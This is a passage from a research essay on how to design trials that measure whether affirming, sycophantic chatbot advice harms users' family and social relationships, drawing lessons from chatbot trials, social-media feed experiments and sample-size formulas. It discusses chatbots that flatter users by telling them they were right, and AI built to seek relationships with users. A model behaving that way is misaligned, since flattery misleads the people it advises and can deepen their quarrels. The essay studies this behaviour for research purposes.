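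"Following the advice" is also an ambiguous outcome for quarrels. The chatbot told the woman to get in touch when she felt ready, so if she is still silent a month later, she can truthfully say she followed its advice. Advice to carry on as before is the easiest to follow, and an affirming chatbot probably gives more of it. A trial about relationships therefore needs to record both what the chatbot recommended and what the person then did.

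Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. These results are weak evidence about social effects, because someone can feel well while neglecting a relative.

### More is not always stronger

Most trials compare two or three styles of chatbot, so they cannot show how the effect changes as a chatbot becomes gradually more affirming. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) show how a trial could measure this, although they varied how much the AI sought a relationship with its user (by joking, claiming feelings and showing a personal interest) rather than how affirming it was.

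The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal workings they could alter. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted it in different amounts to make five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly). Participants in a separate test confirmed that the versions differed in even steps. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

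Attachment to the AI, such as sadness when conversations ended, peaked at a dose of about +0.5 and was lower at the most intense setting. The median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28, closer to the peak than to either extreme. Users may enjoy milder friendliness but be put off when it is heavy-handed.

If affirmation works in the same way, a fifth of the contrast does not produce a fifth of the effect. People may notice and discount a chatbot that agrees with everything, but trust one that agrees a little too often. An experiment with a relentlessly affirming chatbot would then underestimate the effect of a mild skew. Affirmation could also have no effect until it becomes extreme. Researchers could test these possibilities by assigning people to chatbots that endorse 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of users with similar quarrels.

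After four weeks of repeated conversations, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who used the colder versions, by 5.8 points out of 100. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. People were randomly assigned to versions within each trial, but not to one trial or the other, so the comparison between trials is less secure. It still suggests that one-session experiments can miss effects that build up.

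The trial found no effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimate was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This null result is much more informative than those from the three-week trial of affirmation, because the interval is less than half as wide. It rules out all but very small harm from a month of relationship-seeking AI, at least on these scales and in the general population. It doesn't rule out harm from affirmation, because a chatbot can be warm without telling users they were right, and vice versa.

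A comparison of two trials suggests that friendliness and affirmation have different effects over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt more understood over time, and the increase was steeper with the affirming AI. The trials used different models, countries and schedules, which could also explain the difference. But it would be unwise to assume that affirmation loses its appeal just because friendliness did.

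A third trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The conditions the researchers assigned had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

That does not show that heavy use is harmful, because the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more. Letting volunteers decide how often to use a chatbot is more realistic than setting a fixed schedule, but the trial should then compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other, including those who hardly used it.

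### Two weeks without AI

The trials so far gave people a chatbot, but Zhao and colleagues took chatbots away, adapting a design from studies that paid people to leave Facebook. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked access to 36 services and checked for messages sent from other devices.

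Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more socially supported (0.10). Two weeks after the trial, when participants were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

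These results are more relevant to everyday life than those of most chatbot trials, because participants gave up products they already used. But they do not measure the skew, because participants who gave up ChatGPT also lost its help with recipes, coding, shopping and everything else. A fifth of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes.

Participants' accounts suggest a different explanation. Some described asking relatives for recipes or discussing work problems with colleagues instead of using an AI. Such contact could make people less lonely even if every chatbot gave balanced advice. If the woman had been in the two-week group during her quarrel, she might have called a friend for advice, and she would probably have felt less lonely afterwards even if the friend had said the same thing as the chatbot.

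Looking only at participants who ask AI about relationships would not solve the problem. If they were one in ten, there would be about 31 in each group, and the margin of error would be around half a standard deviation. Even with thousands of these participants, the trial would still compare affirming advice with whatever people did instead. To isolate the effect of the affirming skew, researchers would have to give one group more balanced advice and keep everything else the AI does the same.

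The abstention trial also has weaknesses that any version of the design would share. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to help them may have reported that it did. They earned a bonus of $80 for completing the two weeks but only $5.71 for the single day, which may be why 86% of the two-week group finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were its least lonely members, the two-week break would look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data for the uneven dropout, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they measured.

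### What the trials have in common

The table shows how much contact participants had with AI, which models they used, and how many stayed to the end.

| Trial | Contact with AI | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | About 95% returned after two to three weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, study 4 | 12 conversations in three weeks | GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 84% of the AI groups |
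| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | Every weekday for four weeks | Llama-3.1-70B | 89% |
| Zhao and colleagues | None for two weeks or one day | Participants' usual assistants, mid-2026 | 80% |

All four trials recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Some samples matched the national population on characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity, but they still consisted of people who fill in online surveys. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but a volunteer who describes a quarrel because the study requires it may respond differently from someone who opens a chatbot while furious about a message from her sister. The second person may be more easily swayed, or she may ignore anything she doesn't want to hear.

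Researchers who assign the chatbot usually decide what people talk about and how often. If an ordinary user has five conversations a day with an AI and 3.2% of them concern relationships or personal reflection, as in the abstention trial, that makes three or four such conversations in three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had 12 on personal topics, although some of those were about habits such as sleep. The affirming AI in their trial also affirmed people far more consistently than a mildly affirming one would. For both reasons, their trial probably exaggerates the effect of three weeks of ordinary use.

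Trials that assign everyone the same number of conversations with a fixed style of AI can also miss effects, because participants can't seek out affirmation. Outside a trial, users can return to a chatbot that agrees with them, or argue with a balanced one until it agrees too. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of AI and choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one.

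The age of the models is only a partial limitation, because the researchers set the level of affirmation or friendliness themselves. But newer products may be more persuasive, and they often remember earlier conversations. Evidence on whether information about the user changes the AI's influence is mixed. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving the AI personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, letting the AI remember previous chats made little difference to most outcomes. Neither trial tested whether memory strengthens the effect of affirmation. It might, for example, if a chatbot that had heard about a user's last three quarrels with their sister began to treat the sister as the problem.

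Four weeks is also short for a relationship between sisters, and longer studies lose participants. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. But the study did not randomise anyone, and it measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so it cannot show which came first.

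Losses on that scale would be especially damaging in a trial of affirmation. People prefer affirming chatbots, so the affirming group would probably keep more of its members, and after a year the two groups might no longer be comparable. Researchers can limit the damage by paying participants to answer surveys rather than to use the chatbot. Someone who stops using a chatbot because it kept asking about her sister's side of an argument can then still report whether they are speaking.

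## Lessons from experiments on social media feeds

Most of the trials in the previous section gave volunteers a chatbot that researchers had set up. Social media researchers have gone further and altered services that people were already using, mainly by changing the recommender system, the software that decides which posts each person sees and in what order. A typical recommender system predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or watch each post it could show them, and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top.

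Feeds are the closest precedent for affirming AI advice. In both cases, one company controls a small, personalised influence on very many people and can change it overnight. Users can't see what a different version would have given them.

Feed experiments are an imperfect analogy for studies of chatbot advice. A recommender system selects from posts that other people wrote, so researchers can hide one post and leave the rest alone. A chatbot writes a new answer to one person's account of a quarrel, so there are no existing alternatives to choose from. The answer also concerns the user's own conduct, while most feed experiments measured political attitudes. Their results therefore can't predict how large the effects of affirming advice will be, but they are more useful for showing how a study of those effects could mislead.

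### A tiny effect and a dispute over consent

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their own posts would change. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. In one, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed. The other did the same with posts containing negative words. Each experiment had its own control group, for which Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts at random, to separate the effect of seeing less emotion from the effect of seeing fewer posts.

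When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02), and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points (d = 0.001). The people who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the drop in positive words amounts to one word for every five people.

With about 155,000 people posting in each group, even such a small difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a large sample doesn't explain what the difference means. People who see fewer cheerful posts may feel less cheerful, or they may think a cheerful post would look out of place. A chatbot company could likewise detect a tiny change in how millions of users write about their relatives and still not know whether anyone treated a relative differently.

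The experiment is better known for the dispute over consent. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, had decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had conducted the experiment for its own purposes. After an outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (Verma, 2014). Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with people, but warned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. A US senator asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that had already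 complained to the commission.

*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports the view that the criticism led companies to stop talking about such experiments in public while continuing to run them. It also says that the debate may have helped bring about an ethical review process at Facebook.

Consent matters at least as much in experiments on advice, because someone who asks a chatbot about a frightening partner has more at stake than someone whose feed is slightly less cheerful for a week. A company that secretly varied such advice could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and if the public found out, other companies might decide never to publish their own results.

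### Leaving a platform and changing its feed

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. Their well-being improved, their political views became less polarised, and they knew less about the news. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. Zhao and colleagues later adapted this design for AI assistants.

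Like the trial in which people gave up ChatGPT, this one cannot isolate the effect of a single feature, such as how Facebook ranks posts, because participants also lost their groups and their friends' news and gained free time.

The results have also varied. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports larger trials, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Nieman Lab reports that some participants left for six weeks, while the control group left for one. This time, leaving had little or no effect on people's political views or their opinions of opposing parties. The effect on well-being has been more consistent, though small. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines the result of a trial during the 2022 French presidential election with those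 of earlier studies and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations.

Changing a feed can also make people use it less, so the two kinds of experiment overlap. Similarly, people tend to prefer affirming chatbots, so they might ask their chatbot for advice less often if it became less affirming. A trial should therefore record how much people use each version, to help separate the effect of less affirmation from the effect of fewer conversations.

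### Different feeds, similar attitudes

During the 2020 election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run experiments with consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that showed 23,377 people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results of a third experiment, which removed reshared posts.

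| Change to the feed | What people saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, for three months | More political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change in polarisation or other key attitudes |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | More content from the other side, less uncivil language | No measurable effect on eight attitude measures |
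| No reshared posts | Less political news; untrustworthy news sources down from 6.2% to 2.5% | No significant change in polarisation |

All three experiments changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their views. The researchers offered several explanations, most of which would apply to a study of chatbots. Political news was a small part of what people saw on Facebook, just as advice about relationships is a small part of what people ask chatbots for. Three months may be too short to change people's minds, which is also hard to do during a heated election and may be just as hard during a long family feud.

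Another explanation is spillover. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds had not changed, and those friends may have been sharing what the usual algorithm had shown them. Similarly, if the woman in the babysitting quarrel gets a balanced chatbot while her sister and her friends keep using affirming ones, the quarrel may go much as it would have anyway.

Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the collaboration with Meta, as saying that the company set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Wagner still considered the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

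### When the comparison changes during the study

The chronological feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed, which the control group was using. Some of the changes were intended to make untrustworthy news less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that readers of the experiment's results could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

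Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the normal feed than of the chronological one. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy share is set at 100, the normal feed's is 59. If the emergency changes had reduced the normal feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. If the changes applied only to the seven weeks after election day, the gap without them would have been about 32%. So the changes might explain between a fifth and a half of the reported difference. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the news itself was changing.

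Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't cover a control condition that changed partway through the experiment. Their criticism does not overturn the finding on attitudes, because the experiment still assigned participants to feeds at random. It remains a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running that autumn, but the result may not apply to Facebook's feed at other times. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that the feed has continued to change.

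A chatbot trial could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company gives some users a balanced chatbot that tells 50% of people they were right, while everyone else keeps the usual one, which tells 70%. Six weeks into the thirteen-week trial, the company updates the usual chatbot, and it now tells 55% of people they were right. The difference between the groups then averages about 12 percentage points over the whole trial instead of 20. If the researchers don't know about the update, they will overestimate how much affirmation they tested and may dismiss an effect because the difference was too small to reveal it.

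Bagchi and colleagues note that researchers preregister their experiments but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was under study could improve its product during the study. Any agreement with a chatbot company should therefore require the company to report every change to the model and its instructions during the trial, and researchers should regularly test how affirming both versions are.

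### Turning an influence on, and turning it off

The Meta experiments removed the algorithmic feed from people who had been using it, often for years. If the feed had already changed them, removing it might not change them back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the algorithmic feed on and turning it off on X, formerly Twitter.

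In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active US users, recorded which feed they had been using, and randomly assigned each user to one of the two for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. This let the researchers estimate the effect of turning the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

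The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
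| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved them by 0.02, and the reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal (−0.12). Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

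The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who had just switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off did not make people unfollow accounts, and a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had just switched to the algorithm would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

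However, the experiment turned the algorithm on for one group of people and off for another. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose their own feed may also differ in ways that no survey recorded. The followed accounts are a plausible explanation with some direct support, but they may not be the only one.

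For chatbots, the danger is that a company removes the tilt towards affirmation for long-time users, finds no difference and concludes that the tilt never did anything. Let *Y*(past, present) be the number of people, out of a hundred with a family quarrel, who make the first move to end it. With invented numbers:

| Past advice | Present advice | First moves per 100 quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 50 |
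| Balanced | Affirming | 46 |
| Affirming | Affirming | 46 |
| Affirming | Balanced | 46 |

- effect of turning affirmation on = *Y*(balanced, affirming) − *Y*(balanced, balanced) = 46 − 50 = −4
- effect of turning it off = *Y*(affirming, balanced) − *Y*(affirming, affirming) = 46 − 46 = 0

The company would measure only the second effect. It could accurately report that balanced advice made no difference, even though affirming advice had prevented four first moves per hundred quarrels.

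Affirming advice could have lasting effects, much as the feed algorithm left people following accounts it had shown them. After a year of affirming replies, the woman may have blocked her sister's number and stopped confiding in the friend who used to defend her. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, it may have recorded that her sister takes advantage of her, and this may keep influencing its replies even after the company makes it more balanced. None of this is known to happen on a large scale, but a trial that only removes affirmation could not rule it out.

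Removal could also exaggerate the effect. People used to hearing that they were right may take a balanced reply as criticism, and feeling criticised may make them more willing to apologise. The improvement measured in the trial would then reflect the change in tone, and might fade as people got used to balanced advice.

A better design would start with people who have not yet asked a chatbot for personal advice. They should still be easy to find, since most US adults do not use chatbots this way. Researchers would randomly assign them to an affirming or a balanced chatbot for several months, then randomly switch half of each group to the other one. The first stage would measure the effect of turning affirmation on, and the second would measure the effect of turning it off in the same kind of people, which Gauthier and colleagues could not do. The design would not measure the effects of a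 decade of affirming advice, and newcomers may respond differently from people who began asking years ago.

### Changing the feed without the company's help

Gauthier and colleagues could work independently because X happened to offer both feeds. Researchers who want to test a version that no company offers can build their own service. Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) began as a plan to pay 1,600 people to use Bluesky, a smaller platform that allows custom feeds. A journal referee objected that participants would have new, anonymous accounts and would be without their friends and family. Trials that give volunteers an unfamiliar chatbot have a similar weakness.

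A browser extension avoids this problem by altering the service people already use. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. The server then moved those posts down the feed, or added more of them, before the participant saw it. This took about three seconds, and the researchers imposed the same delay on the control groups.

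After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Participants had agreed to take part, but 74% said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so researchers can get informed consent without revealing exactly what a trial is changing.

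Removal had an effect here, unlike in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. The two studies differed in what they measured, but also in what they removed. Switching to a chronological feed keeps the posts of every followed account, whereas the extension moved hostile posts down regardless of who wrote them. A chatbot trial that removes affirmation should likewise check the replies users receive, because a new setting may have little effect if the chatbot's memory of past conversations leads it to side with the user again.

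People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger when asked in the feed itself, but not significantly less in the survey after the experiment. If a chatbot trial asked users how they felt only at the end of a conversation, researchers could mistake a brief change of mood for a lasting one.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment of this kind, tested five alternative ways of ranking posts. It reports results for 9,386 people who used an extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. One version, for example, moved up posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the five versions reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy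 for the other side or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The reduction in hostility is only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten primary outcomes, so it may be due to chance. Hostility was lower with all five versions, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers compared all five with the same control group, so if that group happened to be unusually hostile, every version would appear to reduce hostility. The similar result on X makes a real but small effect more likely.

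Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could achieve more by changing the feed for everyone, since their extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and could not change what other people chose to post. Their experiment can't confirm this. Recruiting and keeping participants was also difficult. The team had budgeted $20 per install, but advertisements cost $50 to $90 per user, according to the Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, so the team turned to market research firms. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed at least one survey, and the final survey received 3,739 responses.

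### What an extension could change in a chatbot

A similar extension could alter conversations on a chatbot's website without the company's cooperation. It could do so in at least four ways.

| What the extension does | In the babysitting quarrel | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to the user's message | Asks the chatbot to consider why the sister rang | The instruction stays in the chat history, where the user may find it |
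| Rewrites the reply before it appears | Removes "you were right" and keeps the rest | The chatbot's next reply builds on words the user never saw |
| Adds a question below the reply | Asks what the sister would say about the weekend | Tests an extra question, not less affirmation |
| Sends the message to another model | Gets a reply from a more balanced chatbot | Loses the usual chatbot's memory and changes much else |

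Rewriting comes closest to removing the skew without changing anything else. It would also give researchers a copy of the exact answer each person would otherwise have received, which feed experiments rarely have. They could grade both versions to measure how much affirmation they had removed. They could also use the original replies to detect whether the company updated its model during the trial, which would avoid the problem Bagchi and colleagues identified.

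The control group would need rewritten replies too. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether people responded to less affirmation or to the rewriting model's style. The extension could paraphrase the control group's replies with the same delay but keep every endorsement. The emotional contagion experiment likewise gave its control group the same amount of interference without the change under study.

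The extension should change replies only enough to match the mild skew being studied. For a 20-point skew, it should change the verdict in about 20 of every 100 conversations, preferably those where independent judges think an apology is due. Removing every endorsement would produce an adviser that never takes anybody's side, rather than a balanced one. The extension should also leave a reply alone if the user mentions threats or fear of a partner, since removing support then could be dangerous.

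Phone use would weaken the treatment, as it did in the feed experiments. If participants have half of their conversations about relationships in the phone app, the browser extension reaches only the other half, and a 20-point reduction in affirmation becomes a 10-point reduction overall. A participant might also read a balanced reply on her laptop, then open the same conversation on her phone and see the original, more affirming reply. Researchers could recruit people who use chatbots mainly on a computer, but those people may ask about work more often than about relationships.

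The extension would affect few conversations. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day, or more than a thousand during the week of treatment. Someone who asks about a relationship once a week would receive about 26 replies in six months, and the extension would change the verdict in perhaps five of them. Each reply may matter much more than a post because it is about the reader's own life, but a study would still need either a great many participants or people who are already in a quarrel when they join.

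## How many people a study needs

Most chatbot users never ask about a relationship, and those who do may get only a few replies a year that differ from what a balanced chatbot would have said. The average effect across all users could therefore be tiny, even if some of those replies end a friendship. Before starting a study, researchers have to work out how many people they need to detect an effect that small. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and the usual target is 80%.

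With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the same as in the formula for comparing transcripts. Estimates vary from sample to sample by a typical amount called the standard error, and an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all studies would fall short, so the formula adds 0.84 standard errors to raise the chance of a significant result to 80%. The formula includes the 2 because both groups' averages are uncertain. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended memorising the formula with 15.7 rounded up to 16.

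| Effect to detect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 0.005 | 630,000 |

Because the formula squares d, an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people to detect. If one group is far larger than the other, such as when a company keeps a small share of its users on an older version, the smaller group needs only about half the number in the table.

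The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each of its four groups. By this formula, it had a 74% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, a 26% chance of detecting 0.10 and a 10% chance of detecting 0.05. With groups of that size, only estimates of at least 0.15 are significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least three times the true size.

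### How dilution produces tiny effects

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users seek relationship advice, that a quarter of those get clearly affirming answers, and that these answers lower satisfaction with other people by d = 0.2, as in the three-week trial. Suppose also that nobody else is affected. The average effect over all users is then:

0.10 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.005

All of these inputs are assumptions. The quarter is loosely based on Anthropic's finding of sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, which is a share of conversations rather than people. Someone who has four such conversations, each with an independent 25% chance, has a 68% chance of getting at least one sycophantic answer. The 0.2 comes from people who had 12 conversations with a consistently affirming AI, so one affirming answer probably has a smaller effect. The required sample is very sensitive to errors in these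 guesses, because doubling any one of them cuts it to a quarter.

A study of all users would need about 630,000 people per group. The two groups together would be about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but they must all be people whose outcomes the researchers measure. If 5% of invited users answered a survey about their relationships, the company would have to invite about 25 million.

### Analysing only the people who ask

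Researchers can reduce the dilution by leaving out users who never ask for relationship advice. Among those who do ask, the average effect is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, ten times the average across all users. The analysis then needs only about 6,300 people per group. Since one user in ten asks, the company has to randomise about 63,000 users per group.

| Who is in the analysis | Average effect (d) | People analysed per group | Users randomised per group |
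|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.005 | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Users who ask for relationship advice | 0.05 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| Users whose question would draw a clearly affirming answer | 0.2 | 390 | 16,000 |

The approach in the last row is appealing but difficult, because researchers can't see which users with the balanced chatbot would have been affirmed by the other one. *Zero to Hero* (2021) addresses this problem for online experiments in general. A chatbot company could avoid the problem by generating both replies to every question, showing the user one and storing the other.

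Restricting the analysis to people who ask for advice is valid only if the type of chatbot does not change who asks. Suppose affirmation has no effect on anyone's quarrels, and researchers count only people who ask for advice in the second month of a trial. In the affirming group, 10,000 people ask, and 5,000 of them make the first move to end their quarrel. The balanced group would have had the same numbers, but 1,000 particularly stubborn people disliked their first replies and stopped asking. Only 200 of those people make the first move, which leaves 4,800 of the 9,000 who still ask, or 53%. Balanced advice appears to have increased first moves by 3 percentage points, a larger effect (d = 0.07) than the one the researchers were looking for.

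*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) reports that at one time about 10% of LinkedIn's experiments restricted to affected users were biased. In one, the company tested ways of recommending jobs to members who weren't actively looking for work. The better version made some of them start looking, so they no longer qualified for the experiment and dropped out of the analysis.

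Chen and colleagues check for such bias by comparing the groups' sizes. If the company assigned equal numbers of users to each chatbot, a split of 10,000 to 9,000 among those who ask would almost never happen by chance. Equal numbers don't prove that the groups are comparable, though, because a chatbot could drive away 1,000 stubborn people and attract 1,000 conciliatory ones.

It is safer to select people by behavior the chatbots could not yet have affected. Researchers could use behavior from the three months before the trial, or include everyone from their first request for relationship advice onwards, whether or not they ask again. If the two chatbots differ only in their relationship advice, they cannot have influenced who makes that first request.

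The restriction also assumes that people who never ask are unaffected, which is doubtful for the sister in the babysitting quarrel. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a solution for experiments that randomise whole groups, which is to keep every member of any group in which at least one person qualifies. A trial that randomises families would then keep both sisters if either of them asked.

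### Rare but serious outcomes

For yes-or-no outcomes such as separation, Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a version of the formula that uses the average of the two groups' rates, p:

n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (difference in rates)²

To detect a rise in yearly separations from 2.0% to 2.1%, a study needs:

n = 15.7 × 0.0205 × 0.9795 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 315,000 people per group

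Most studies would miss such a rise, yet among 100 million people it would mean 100,000 more separations a year.

A rise of that size would also be surprisingly large if only one user in ten asks for relationship advice. To raise the average for all users from 2.0% to 2.1%, the rate among those who ask would have to rise from 2% to 3%. If their rate rose only to 2.1%, the average for all users would rise to 2.01%, and a study of all users would need about 31 million people per group. A study restricted to those who ask would need 315,000 people per group, and finding them would take 3.15 million users per group. Even this smaller rise would mean that 10,000 more people out of 100 million users separate each year.

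### What makes a study more or less efficient

The table starts from the 6,300 people per group needed to detect d = 0.05 and changes one thing at a time. The correlations are plausible guesses.

| Change to the study | Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for each person's score before the trial | Correlation of 0.7 with the later score | 3,200 |
| Average four surveys instead of using one | Correlation of 0.6 between any two | 4,400 |
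| Use a more reliable scale | Reliability rises from 0.64 to 0.90 | 4,500 |
| Randomise couples together | Correlation of 0.5 between partners | 9,400 |
| Randomise towns, with 1,000 people measured in each | Correlation of 0.01 within towns | 69,000 |
| Lose people before the final survey | 20% drop out at random | 7,800 |
| Test ten outcomes instead of one | Significance level of 0.5% for each | 10,600 |

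Adjusting for baseline scores reduces the number of people needed, because people differ much more from each other than they change over a few months. If scores before and after the trial correlate at r, adjustment multiplies the number needed by 1 − r², which is 0.51 here. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for baseline scores for most of their primary outcomes. Adjustment helps much less with separation, because no earlier score predicts well who will separate.

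Averaging repeated surveys evens out good and bad days, and a more reliable scale reduces random error within each survey. These reductions in sample size overlap, so a study that used all three methods would not get the full benefit of each. But if the effect takes six months to appear, including earlier surveys in the average dilutes it.

Randomising groups reduces efficiency because members of a group resemble each other, so each additional member provides less new information. The number of people needed is multiplied by:

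1 + (m − 1)ρ

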